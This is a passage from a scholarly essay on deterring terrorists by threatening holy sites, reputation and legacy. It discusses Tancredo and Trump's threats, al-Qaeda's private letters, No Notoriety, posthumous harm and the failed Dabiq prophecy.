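The main treaty on the subject is the Hague Convention of 1954, which protects property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people", whether religious or secular. Article 4 obliges states not to attack such property or use it in ways that would expose it to attack. A state may set these duties aside only when military necessity imperatively requires it. That exception might have covered an attack on a fortified temple, though not every way of conducting one. Article 4 also bans reprisals against such property, with no exception for military necessity.

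Article 53 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids acts of hostility against historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of "the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples". It too prohibits reprisals. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and joined the Hague Convention only in 2009, after both of Tancredo's statements. By then Saudi Arabia had been a party to both for many years.

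Bombing Mecca to punish a terrorist attack would be a reprisal, and therefore illegal under both treaties even if it killed no one. Neither provision mentions threats, but the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force unlawfully, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so would a declared readiness to use it. On that view, threatening to bomb Mecca would be illegal even if the government hoped never to do it.

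President Donald Trump came close to such a threat in January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. He wrote on Twitter that the United States had chosen 52 Iranian sites, one for each American held hostage in Tehran from 1979 to 1981, and would hit them very hard if Iran struck Americans or American property. He said some were important to "Iranian culture". The next day he told reporters that if Iranians could kill and maim Americans, it made no sense that Americans could not touch their cultural sites.

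The head of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, reminded the United States and Iran of their treaty obligations. Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, said the armed forces would follow the laws of war, and confirmed that this ruled out attacking cultural sites. On 7 January Trump said he liked to obey the law. That night Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Nobody died, though more than a hundred Americans suffered brain injuries, and the United States did not respond with force.

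Trump's threat did not prevent the kind of attack he had warned Iran against. It may still have helped to limit the attack, since Iran gave Iraq some warning and did not strike again. But Iran's rulers may also have held back to protect their army, their economy and their own lives, and Trump's threat against cultural sites had lasted only three days. The episode is more useful as evidence about credibility, because Trump's own defence secretary contradicted him almost at once, even though Trump controlled the armed forces and seemed willing to carry out the threat.

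### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Some people might think it wrong to destroy a shrine but still favour threatening to, if the threat would prevent a massacre. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined this kind of case in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), with nuclear retaliation in mind. He imagined a situation where only a sincere intention to retaliate is likely to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, but retaliating after an attack would be wrong because it would kill innocent people and save nobody. Judged by its likely results, forming the intention is right. But most people also accept that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong, and in this situation the two judgements can't both be true.

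Kavka gave up the general principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. He concluded that such an intention can be right when its purpose is to prevent the occasion for acting on it. But a rational and moral leader knows that once deterrence has failed he will have every reason not to retaliate, so he can't sincerely intend to. He would have to make himself a worse person first, or hand the decision to someone with fewer scruples.

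Other philosophers keep the principle. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that a conditional intention to kill innocent people is already murderous, however much good may come of it. A bluff would avoid that particular wrong, but governments find it hard to bluff because the officers who would carry out the order must believe it might come, and the politicians must keep up the pretence in public, which Tancredo did not manage for even a month.

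The Mecca proposal has trouble even on Kavka's more permissive view, because he assumed that the threat would probably work and that retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack. If the threat cut the chance of a nuclear attack from 2% to 1%, and the United States were certain to retaliate after an attack, it would remove a one-point risk of attack but create a one-point risk of destroying Mecca, a city of about two million people. The threat would then reduce total expected harm only if the retaliation did less harm than the attack. If the threat cut the chance only to 1.5%, the retaliation would have to do less than a third as much harm as the attack. Neither calculation includes the anger that the threat itself would cause, which could make an attack more likely.

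In *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, Fisher (2007) argued that the same moral reluctance made such threats useless in practice. He accepted that terrorists could in theory be deterred, but said this would require measures such as toppling governments and killing terrorists' relatives. He wrote that because Americans care about justice and their reputation for virtue, their enemies would not expect them to do such things, and public arguments over the treatment of prisoners would confirm that expectation. A very large and indiscriminate threat may therefore be less believable than a modest one. Fisher called Tancredo's statement "reckless" and used the uproar that followed to illustrate the problem.

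Fisher is right that a democracy has trouble making an atrocity sound likely, as the reactions of the State Department in 2007 and of Esper in 2020 confirm. But he is too confident that believable brutal threats would deter terrorists. His evidence includes the unconfirmed story of the KGB and the kidnappers in Beirut, and an Israeli general's account of a merchant in Gaza who talked his son out of a suicide bombing after an Israeli agent threatened the family's home and business. Neither story involves a holy place. Americans might also abandon their scruples after a nuclear attack, since, as Fisher himself points out, public outrage after September 2001 made people more tolerant of harsh measures.

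Self-interest might hold the United States back even then. In 1945 American bombers burned more than 60 Japanese cities, so concern for civilians did little to restrain them. Yet Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, insisted on removing Kyoto, with its ancient temples and shrines, from the list of targets for the atomic bomb. He wrote in his diary that destroying it would cause bitterness that might push the Japanese towards the Soviet Union after the war. A president deciding whether to bomb Mecca would face the same problem with every Muslim country whose bases, oil or intelligence the United States needed. A terrorist could expect the president to hold back for that reason, even without believing in American virtue.

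## Threatening reputation and legacy

A government that would never bomb a shrine may still be willing to disgrace its enemies, which takes no force and need not hurt anyone innocent. It can threaten their reputation, meaning what their constituency thinks of them now, or the legacy they leave when they die. Both are separate from the success of their cause. Guy Fawkes's attempt to blow up the English parliament in 1605 only made life harder for the Catholics he wanted to help, yet people in Britain still know his name. Leon Trotsky helped the Bolsheviks win power, but Stalin's censors later cut him out of the official histories.

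A state can threaten a person's reputation or legacy only if it can influence the opinions of people that person respects. It rarely can with militants, who tend to respect people who distrust the government. Threatening a legacy is even harder, because the audience includes people who aren't born yet.

### Delegitimization

The most developed theory of threats to reputation is deterrence by delegitimization. Delegitimizing violence means weakening the moral or religious justification a movement gives for it. Alex Wilner, a Canadian political scientist, proposed the theory in 2011. Long and Wilner applied it to al-Qaeda's story about itself in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida* (2014), and Wilner restated both works in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart.

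The theory starts from al-Qaeda's need to justify its actions. Islamic law generally treats suicide as a sin, so a group that uses suicide bombers has to persuade its recruits and public that these deaths are an exception. Al-Qaeda cites religious rulings and places each attack in a larger story in which enemies are attacking Muslims everywhere and al-Qaeda is defending them. Long and Wilner call this story a metanarrative.

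Al-Qaeda does not control the texts and traditions it cites, so its critics can use them too. If a scholar persuades the audience that a ruling misreads the law, the violence starts to look like ordinary murder. Some would-be bombers then stay at home for fear of sinning, and donors and hosts become less willing to help. Leaders who foresee this have a reason to avoid acts that would cause it. Long and Wilner thought "fear of narrative collapse", or of a popular backlash, might influence some leaders.

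Wilner presents delegitimization as a third kind of deterrence, alongside punishment and denial. In terms of the earlier inequality, it looks more like a mixture of several things. A man who comes to think an attack is sinful values its success less, which lowers *B*. A group that loses its donors and hosts is less likely to succeed, which lowers *p*, as denial does. Only the leaders' fear of losing the public's respect belongs under *H*. Persuading someone that killing is wrong may be the best result of all, but it isn't deterrence, because deterrence stops people from doing something they still want to do.

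Brahimi (2010), in *Crushed in the Shadows*, explains why al-Qaeda was especially vulnerable to this kind of criticism. Osama bin Laden accepted that civilians are normally immune from attack, but he argued that American civilians could be killed because they voted for and paid taxes to a government that killed Muslims. He also argued that Muslims could do to Americans what Americans did to them, and that the 11 September attacks were aimed at symbols of American power, so the civilian deaths were a side effect. None of these arguments works when the victims are Muslims. Most Saudis had never elected a government to massacre anyone. Killing Muslims makes no sense as retaliation against America for killing Muslims. And someone who bombs a crowded market cannot easily claim that the shoppers' deaths were a side effect. Bin Laden also said that he was defending the umma, the worldwide community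 of Muslims, but his affiliates were now bombing its members.

### What al-Qaeda's leaders wrote in private

In July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. Zarqawi's men had been bombing Shia civilians and filming themselves beheading hostages. According to extracts in The Washington Times (2005), Zawahiri told him that popular support was their "strongest weapon", that without it the movement would be "crushed in the shadows", and that more than half the battle was taking place in the media. He urged Zarqawi to stop attacking the Shia and pointed out that he could shoot his prisoners instead of beheading them.

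Some people suspected a forgery because American forces had intercepted the letter and Washington published it that October. Garamone (2005), in *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics*, reported that intelligence officials had the "highest confidence" in it, but those officials had an interest in embarrassing al-Qaeda. Hudson Institute's *The Zawahiri Letter and the Strategy of Al Qaeda* concluded that analysis of the text could not settle the question. Better evidence came in June 2006, after an American air strike killed Zarqawi and soldiers found a letter in his safe house from a senior figure called Atiyah, which treats Zawahiri's letter as genuine. A translation accompanies *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, 2006). This second letter isn't fully independent confirmation, because it also reached the public through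 al-Qaeda's enemies. But bin Laden's papers, which American forces captured in 2011, show the same worries.

Atiyah, whom Brahimi identifies as a Libyan aide to bin Laden, had fought in Algeria in the early 1990s. Islamist insurgents there later lost public support by massacring villagers. Atiyah reminded Zarqawi of Algeria and asked what use a successful strike was if it made ordinary Muslims doubt the justice of the cause. He told Zarqawi to stop killing popular Sunni leaders and to consult bin Laden before widening the war. He also wrote that finding messengers to carry letters mattered more than "some operations like the recent operation of the hotels in Amman".

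Those operations took place on 9 November 2005, when Zarqawi's bombers killed about 60 people at three hotels in the Jordanian capital, many of them guests at a wedding. The Pew Research Center had polled Jordanians that spring, and it polled them again a year later:

| Jordanians who had or thought | Spring 2005 | Spring 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Some or a lot of confidence in bin Laden | 60% | 24% |
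| Suicide bombing of civilians often or sometimes justified | 57% | 29% |

The bombings may not account for the whole change. Confidence in bin Laden also fell in Pakistan over the same year, from 51% to 38%, and some Jordanians may have become more cautious about admitting sympathy for him to a stranger. But confidence fell much further in Jordan, where thousands also marched against Zarqawi and dozens of members of his tribe disowned him in newspaper advertisements. He cared enough to release a recording insisting that the bombers had not been aiming at the wedding.

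Al-Qaeda's leaders still worried about its reputation after Zarqawi's death. *Extreme Makeover, Jihadist Edition* (Gartenstein-Ross and Barr, 2015) describes a letter of May 2010 in which bin Laden complained that the movement had lost the sympathy of Muslims through indiscriminate attacks. He proposed a "new phase" in which affiliates would take more care to avoid killing Muslims. Another official suggested changing the organisation's name. In January 2011 Adam Gadahn, an American who worked on al-Qaeda's propaganda, advised bin Laden to cut ties with the Iraqi branch because it was harming al-Qaeda's reputation.

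### How far the fear restrained them

These letters show that leaders who were willing to die still feared losing Muslim support, but they are weaker evidence that this fear prevented attacks. Zarqawi was ruining al-Qaeda's reputation and largely ignored his superiors. The leaders who worried most about that reputation were hiding near the Afghan border and could barely get a message to him. In February 2006 bombers, almost certainly from his organisation, destroyed the golden dome of a Shia shrine at Samarra, which set off some of the worst sectarian killing of the war.

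Gartenstein-Ross and Barr judge that Zawahiri and Atiyah objected for strategic rather than moral reasons, and that al-Qaeda later seemed to care more about keeping its atrocities off camera than about avoiding them. In December 2013, for example, its Yemeni branch claimed credit for an attack on the defence ministry's compound, in which its men killed medical staff at a hospital. It apologised only after state television showed a gunman shooting doctors. Threatening a group's reputation can therefore encourage it to hide its crimes.

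The fear of losing public support may also be temporary. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2005) listed the need to keep popular support, at least until jihadists were in power, among the main points of Zawahiri's letter. A group that wants support in order to gain power has less to fear from public disgust once it can rule by force.

Even while it lasts, fear for their reputation deters fanatics only from harming people their audience cares about. In April 2004 Jordan announced that it had stopped a huge chemical attack by Zarqawi in Amman. Dunn (2007), in *Deterrence Today*, notes that Muslims criticised the plan online. Zarqawi admitted the plot but denied that it involved chemicals, and said he would have used a chemical bomb on Israeli cities if he had one. He evidently expected his admirers to object more to the choice of victims than to the weapon. In a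 2010 letter, bin Laden likewise urged his followers to spare Muslims and concentrate on killing Americans. Dunn wanted to use Muslim opinion to discourage al-Qaeda from using nuclear or biological weapons, but conceded that this might not protect Western countries at all.

Concern for prestige can even lead to more violence. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003 because al-Qaeda had something better in mind. If that is right, Zawahiri was worried about seeming unambitious, and a government that mocked al-Qaeda as weak might only have encouraged him.

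### Who deters whom

In all these cases the public inflicted the loss. Leaders who held back for fear of public anger were deterred, but a state can take credit only if it made the loss larger or more likely. Suppose a group thinks a bombing that kills Muslims has a 40% chance of turning its supporters against it, and a government could raise that chance to 60% by making sure everyone hears from the survivors. The government would then be responsible for a third of the deterrent effect. Jordan did something similar after the hotel bombings by televising a woman whose explosive belt had failed to go off, though by then it could influence only later attacks.

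Sin describes a related model, triadic deterrence, in which a state puts pressure on a third party that has influence over the group. His example is an American warning that Iran will answer for what Hezbollah does. Nobody can give the Muslim public an order like that, but relying on the public has two advantages. First, the state doesn't have to convince anyone of its own resolve, because a massacre will disgust people whether or not a government wants it to. Second, the disgust depends on what the group does, so *q* is high and *r* is low without anyone making a promise. A government loses this second advantage if it smears the group constantly, regardless of how the group behaves.

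Sin also distinguishes deterring terrorism as a tactic from deterring it as a strategy. Al-Qaeda's letters are evidence only about tactics, because its leaders had second thoughts about beheadings and killing Sunnis but never considered giving up violence.

### Messengers the audience will believe

A government may discredit the case against a fanatical group by making that case itself. From 2013 the US State Department argued with jihadists on social media under its own name, in a campaign called Think Again Turn Away. Critics complained that this gave obscure extremists a famous opponent and a larger audience. Experts who reviewed the work in 2015 doubted that the government should be doing it openly. The following year the department set up a new office meant to rely more on local partners.

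Dunn had recommended that Western governments encourage moderate Muslim leaders to speak instead. He saw two obstacles: Sunni Islam has no central authority to settle doctrinal disputes, and anyone can publish a ruling online. In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued one permitting weapons of mass destruction, and in 2007 Dunn complained that nobody had answered it. Kamolnick (2012), in *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda*, proposed a "jihad-realist" argument, which attacks al-Qaeda's terrorism on the basis of Islamic law. This could reach people who believe in armed jihad and would never listen to a moderate, but the American government could hardly make the argument itself.

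Former militants have more standing. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, known as Dr Fadl, led Egyptian Islamic Jihad before Zawahiri and wrote books that al-Qaeda used to justify its violence. In 2007 he published a new book that rejected much of what he had taught. But he wrote it in an Egyptian prison, and Zawahiri asked sarcastically whether the cells now had fax machines, and whether they shared a line with the electric-shock machines. Zawahiri then wrote a reply of nearly 200 pages, so he must have thought some of his readers would take the book seriously anyway.

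A state may do better to change its behaviour than its message. Kamolnick's later work, *Countering Radicalization and Recruitment to Al-Qaeda*, advised the United States to examine how its policies affected Muslims, because al-Qaeda's story depended on the claim that America was at war with Islam. Dunn noted that Indonesians' opinion of the United States improved sharply after it sent help to victims of the 2004 tsunami, while the invasion of Iraq worsened opinion elsewhere. But such a policy weakens a movement's story whether or not the movement attacks anyone, so it is persuasion, not a threat.

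### Herostratus

Some people want fame but don't care about any constituency. In 356 BC, Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus, one of the largest in the Greek world. According to the Roman writer Valerius Maximus, he confessed under torture that he had done it to spread his name throughout the world. The Ephesians passed a decree to abolish his memory, but the historian Theopompus recorded his name, which is now better known than that of almost anyone else who lived in the city.

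The decree came too late to deter Herostratus. It could have deterred imitators, but only if they thought that writers outside Ephesus would respect it too. Refusing fame to someone like Herostratus is deterrence by denial, because he wants to be famous, even as a criminal, and has no good name to lose. Threatening a person's reputation is deterrence by punishment, and it requires someone who already has a good name to protect, such as the founder of a movement or an AI developer who hopes that history will honour the invention. They may dread being remembered as murderers.

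### Bin Laden's grave

American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan on 2 May 2011, and within a day the navy had buried him in the Arabian Sea. Officials said that sailors had washed the body and wrapped it in a white sheet, as Islamic custom requires. They also said that no country had been willing to take the body and that they did not want his grave to become a shrine. The head of al-Azhar, the leading centre of Sunni learning, condemned a burial at sea as an affront to religious values.

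The worry about a shrine was reasonable. Neo-Nazis had gathered for years at the Bavarian grave of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, until the parish and his family had the remains removed in July 2011. But people may still remember a man without a grave. After the British hanged the Indian revolutionary Bhagat Singh in 1931, they burned his body secretly at night beside the river Sutlej. After independence, India built a national memorial near the spot.

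Nothing suggests that the prospect of having no grave would have deterred bin Laden. Nobody had threatened him with it, and many of his fellow Salafis, who follow a very strict form of Sunni Islam, disapprove of elaborate tombs. In a message broadcast in 2003, he quoted an old poem whose speaker asks for a grave in the belly of an eagle. He wanted admirers to remember him as a martyr, and the Americans had no way to stop them from doing so.

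### Refusing to name mass killers

In 2012 a gunman killed twelve people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. The parents of one victim, Alex Teves, founded No Notoriety, a campaign that asks journalists to use the killer's name and picture as little as possible when they report on such attacks. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, promised never to say his name.

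At least some killers want fame. The man who shot and killed nine people at an Oregon college in 2015 had written online that another murderer had been unknown and was now known by everyone, and that killing more people seemed to bring more attention. The criminologist Adam Lankford reported in 2016 that rampage shooters who sought fame killed and wounded more people than those who did not.

There is also some evidence that one attack leads to another. Sherry Towers and colleagues (2015) studied the timing of American mass killings and estimated that each one involving guns prompted about 0.3 more, with the extra risk lasting about 13 days. They found no such effect for shootings with fewer deaths, which seldom make the national news. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that news coverage spreads the idea.

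Michael Jetter and Jay Walker tried to measure the effect of news coverage on mass shootings, using the evening news on the American network ABC. Coverage and shootings could rise together for some other reason, so they looked at weeks when natural disasters had pushed shootings off the programme. They estimated that coverage caused more than half of the mass shootings in their sample. This estimate is hard to believe, because many shootings in such databases begin as quarrels between people who know each other. James Alan Fox and colleagues (2021) studied mass public shootings, where fame is a more plausible motive, but found that although the shootings led to a great deal of coverage, the coverage had little effect on later shootings, at least in the short term.

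None of these studies tests what happens when journalists leave out a killer's name. He might be content with weeks of anonymous coverage, or might care only about a few admirers who will learn his name anyway. The Christchurch gunman wrote for an online subculture of white supremacists. New Zealand banned his manifesto and the video of the attack, and its politicians and newspapers were unusually restrained, but within five months gunmen in California, Texas and Norway had praised him as an example. Leaving out the name has few drawbacks and spares the victims' families some pain, which is reason enough to do it, but its effect on the number of attacks is unknown.

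### Whether anyone can harm the dead

Threats to legacy also raise a philosophical puzzle, because the state would carry them out after the person has died. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, argued that death is nothing to us, because it hasn't come while we exist and we no longer exist once it does. He thought that all good and bad lie in experience. If so, nothing that happens after a person's death can be bad for them, because they won't experience it.

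The American philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected this in *Harm to Others* (1984). He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests, and people have interests in many things besides their own experiences. Suppose someone spreads a vicious lie about a man among people whose good opinion he values, and he never finds out. Feinberg thought the lie harms him anyway, because he wanted to have their respect, not merely to feel that he had it. If a living person can suffer a harm he never learns about, then his ignorance after death doesn't rule out posthumous harm.

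An Epicurean can still reply that the living victim at least exists. A harm needs someone to suffer it and a time when they suffer it, and a dead person seems to provide neither. In *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), George Pitcher agreed that nobody can harm a corpse, but argued that the victim is the person as they were when alive, who cared about something that was going to fail. This does not require later events to change the past. Pitcher's example was that if the world were destroyed during the term of the president after Ronald Reagan, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, if a woman's life's work collapses a year after her death, it was already true while she lived that she was working on something that would not last. Feinberg adopted this account.

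Pitcher's answer solves the problem of timing, but it doesn't show that failures a person never feels make that person's life worse, and an Epicurean can still deny it. Also, not every wish that comes true benefits the person who had it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, hoping that she recovers from an illness, and then forgetting about her. If she recovers years later, this hardly makes his life go better. A natural response is to count only wishes about one's own life and what one has tried to do with it. A person's good name and life's work meet this condition more easily than most things that happen after a death.

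It can also be rational to care about something that won't affect one's own welfare. Parents buy life insurance for their children's benefit. Epicurus himself left a will that provided for his school, for the children of a dead friend and for yearly celebrations of his birthday. Cicero teased him for this, but the arrangements were inconsistent with his views only if he expected to benefit from them.

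The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that what happens after we die matters much more to us than we realise. By "afterlife" he means the continued existence of other people after our own deaths. He asks us to imagine learning that we will live out our normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most of us would be appalled and would lose interest in many of our projects. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in looking for a cure that could take fifty years to find.

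Our loved ones would die in that scenario, so Scheffler adds another, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects people would still despair. If he is right, much of what we value now depends on strangers who don't exist yet. In some respects their existence matters more to us than our own survival, since we carry on with our work knowing that we will die.

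Critics have replied that Scheffler exaggerates. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that we would still have reasons to enjoy music and friendship and to relieve pain, and Susan Wolf suggested that people facing extinction might come to see that caring for one another was still worthwhile. Scheffler's predictions about how people would feel are also untested. But his critics mostly accept that some activities depend on successors, and the work of a revolutionary or the founder of a religion is a clear example. Such people need someone to continue what they began, so they have something to lose after they die even if they don't care about fame.

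A state can deter someone by threatening his legacy without settling whether disgrace after death would harm him, because *H* in the inequality is the loss as the target sees it when he decides what to do. A man who dreads posthumous disgrace will hold back even if Epicurus was right and his dread is a mistake. If a man has never given posthumous disgrace a thought, threatening him with it will achieve nothing, even if Feinberg was right that it may be a real harm to him.

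A threat to a man's legacy is hard to make credible because he will be dead before he can see whether the state keeps its word. He has to guess how future governments, historians and admirers will behave, and he may trust his admirers more than the state. It is also hard to assure him that restraint will protect his reputation, because he may expect the authorities to call him a monster whatever he does. The threat therefore has to reach him while he still has a good name, and he must believe that restraint would preserve it.

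## Beliefs that make these threats fail

Threatening a person's legacy works only if he believes his good name depends on what he does. The other threats discussed so far also depend on the target's beliefs, and four beliefs found in many committed movements can make them fail. Each belief removes a different condition that deterrence requires, so each leaves different threats usable.

### Four beliefs

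The state can't deter someone by threatening his cause if he thinks its victory is certain whatever anyone does. Some Marxists saw the fall of capitalism this way, and some people who welcome the replacement of humanity by AI call it inevitable. But the belief also weakens his own reasons for acting, since an attack can't improve the cause's chances if he thinks they are already 100%.

Few people are quite that sure, and if a man has even a little doubt, a threat to his cause can deter him. Suppose he thinks the cause has a 99% chance of success if he holds back, 99.5% after an unanswered attack and 98% after an answered one. If he cares only about the cause, he should hold back when *q*, the chance of an answer, exceeds 1/3. That is the same threshold as in the earlier example, where the cause had only a 20% chance. But his choice now changes the cause's chance of success by only a percentage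 point or so, and any other motive can easily outweigh that. If he also expects a heavenly reward for attacking, worth 2% as much to him as victory, *q* would have to exceed 5/3, which is impossible, so no threat to the cause can stop him. A state can't threaten a heavenly reward, but if the other motive is pay, rank or fame, it can threaten that instead. He may also fear that victory will come later, or that he won't live to see it.

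If destruction is itself the goal, retaliation gives the attacker what he wants, so *H* is negative and a credible threat only encourages him. An attacker who wants only his own death may still care about his comrades, his cause and his name, so a state can threaten those. Against someone who wants everything destroyed, including his own movement, the state can only try to make the attack fail. Such people are rare. Even Shoko Asahara of Aum Shinrikyo, who preached that a catastrophic war was coming, taught that his followers could survive it.

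A third belief is that persecution proves the cause right. The early Christian writer Tertullian said that the blood of martyrs was the seed of Christians. *Fidelity to the truth of Christ* describes a Catholic college that sang a hymn of thanksgiving when it learned that a former student had been executed in England. Even if people who think like this do not want to suffer, they gain something from it, which offsets part of *H*. They may also expect persecution however they behave. *The Victimization Narrative* (Perk, 2018) points out that after attacks in Tehran in June 2017, Iran's Revolutionary Guard appeared to blame Saudi Arabia and the United States, although Islamic State had claimed responsibility. A government that is blamed for things it did not do will struggle to convince people that they will be safe if they show restraint.

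Prison, execution and official condemnation therefore lose much of their force against such people. Criticism from within the faith keeps more of its force because it is harder to describe as persecution. So do quiet setbacks, such as a loss of donors. Elizabeth Castelli, a historian of early Christianity quoted in Ancient Jew Review's *Do Martyrs Matter in Martyrdom*, calls martyrdom "the product of interpretative retelling", so it needs both a storyteller and an audience. The belief may also be confined to a movement's core. The executions of English Catholics produced famous martyrs, but most of the country conformed to the Protestant church over several generations, for many reasons, including the penalties for refusing.

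The last belief is that the act is a duty whatever its results. Someone who holds it doesn't weigh costs and benefits, so threats to his life, group, shrine or legacy all fail. Atran's devoted actors come close to this. But most duties have conditions. Muslim jurists have often held that people too weak to have any prospect of success are not required to fight, so guards and barriers can sometimes remove the duty as well as the opportunity. People can also put off a duty that has no deadline.

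Holtmann (2012), in *The Concept of Deterrence in Arab and Muslim Thought*, argues that jihadists regard death at the enemy's hands as a reward but also fear God's punishment, and might hold back if they came to doubt that God approved of the attack. Using that fear, as he suggests, is a form of delegitimization and works by persuasion rather than deterrence.

### The prophecy about Dabiq

Islamic State treated victory at Dabiq, a town in northern Syria, as certain, and then lost the town. Dabiq has about 3,500 people and little strategic value, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ISIS suffers major symbolic defeat with loss of Dabiq*. But a saying attributed to Muhammad makes it the site of a great battle between Muslims and Christians before the end of the world. In this prophecy, two-thirds of the Muslims flee or die, and the rest go on to conquer Constantinople. Someone who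 accepts the prophecy can interpret even terrible losses as a sign that it is coming true.

Brookings' *Apocalypse delayed* recounts that the Islamic State showed little interest in Dabiq until 2014, when it was taking territory nearby. That July it named its English-language magazine after the town, which it captured a few weeks later. In October it released a video of European fighters daring its enemies to come. Threatening to attack Dabiq would have been useless by then, since the group was asking for an attack.

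Syrian rebels backed by Turkey took the town on 16 October 2016. A press analysis carried by Annabaa (2016) reported that Islamic State had put 1,200 fighters there but gave up after a day's battle. An opponent of Islamic State quoted in HeraldNet's *ISIS flees village where it prophesied doomsday battle* said the group left without a fight. Either way, its fighters did not act as if the fate of the world depended on holding the town.

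Supporters began preparing excuses before Dabiq fell. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *After losses in Syria and Iraq, Islamic State moves the goal posts* quotes the scholar Will McCants, who observed followers "frantically" explaining that this was not the prophesied battle. The group's media pointed out that no crusader army had appeared. The rebels who took Dabiq were indeed Muslims, as Lall (2016) noted in *ISIS is right on this point*. Others said that the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, had foreseen the retreat in a dream. A new magazine, *Rumiyah*, or "Rome", had already moved the final battle to Rome and distinguished lesser battles from the prophesied one.

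The prophecy set no date and required an enemy who had not arrived, so nobody could disprove it by taking the town. Threatening it was therefore nearly useless. The leaders had more reason to fear losing their fighters. The Soufan Center's *The Islamic State After Dabiq and Mosul* cites the decision not to make a stand at Dabiq as evidence of the group's pragmatism. Iraq's offensive to retake Mosul, a much more valuable city, began within a day, and Islamic State fought there for nine months. Its leaders seem to have cared more about their army and their government than about the prophecy. However, nobody had offered to spare Dabiq in return for restraint, so the episode is evidence of what the leaders valued, but not of whether a deterrent threat would have worked.

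Little is known about how the loss affected ordinary followers. Shiraz Maher, a researcher on jihadism at King's College London, told WGBH in *The Islamic State's branding crisis* (2016) that the group faced some ridicule. The opponent quoted by HeraldNet claimed that even the group's members no longer believed their commanders, but he had a motive to discredit it. Recruitment figures don't help much, because the number of foreigners joining had already collapsed. An American general said in April 2016 that it had fallen from as many as 2,000 a month to about 200, after the group had lost ground and Turkey had tightened its border. Some followers kept their faith, since they went on fighting as guerrillas after the group lost its last territory in 2019.

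### Whether failure strengthens belief

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that committed believers who support one another may respond to a failed prophecy by believing more firmly and seeking converts. If so, ruining a movement's vision would strengthen the movement, and a government would gain nothing by threatening to do it.

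Their evidence came from a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who thought she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences. When no saucer came, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers, and most of the committed members kept their faith.

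Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly opened papers to challenge nearly all of this. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's messages from space told her to spread the news, and three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". *When Prophecy Fails* also treated similar events differently. A cemetery-plot salesman who called in early December got more than an hour of instruction, but the book included this in a period when the group made little effort to recruit. It used the hour and a half given to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the group's zeal.

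The researchers also interfered. Riecken, one of the study's authors, helped bring about its most famous moment, Martin's message about God's mercy. Her followers revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, followed him and gave a speech comparing his own treatment by the newspapers to the crucifixion. Riecken then returned and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message.

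Kelly has strong evidence of the earlier recruiting and the interference, but weaker evidence that belief died. He reports that Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and he counts this as recanting. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted, which sounds at least as much like the reinterpretation Festinger's theory predicts. Martin went on channelling messages for decades and attracted new followers, though their 24 volumes of her teachings neither defend nor describe the 1954 prediction. Kelly replies that only faith in that prediction tests the theory. He may be right about the psychology, but to a state, a militant who gives up a date and keeps the cause is as dangerous as before.

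Studies of other groups have found mixed results. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) observed Pentecostals who had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. Kelly cites the study as a failure to replicate both enduring conviction and recruitment, but Hardyck and Braden reported that the group kept its faith and didn't seek converts. The Jehovah's Witnesses survived several failed dates, although two studies found that the failures hurt recruitment. Kelly also warns that reviews overrepresent surviving sects, because those that collapse leave fewer traces. In another paper, he rechecked five cases that one influential review had listed as survivals and found that two groups had fallen apart at once and a third had lost many members.

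Most movements therefore seem to lose members when a prediction fails, even if some believers explain the failure away. This helps a government trying to break up a movement, but it is less useful for deterrence, because the threat has to worry people before anything has failed. People who are sure that the saucers are coming don't worry about the prediction failing. Leaders with private doubts have more to fear, but they are also best placed to change the predicted date.

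### The dispute over Iran

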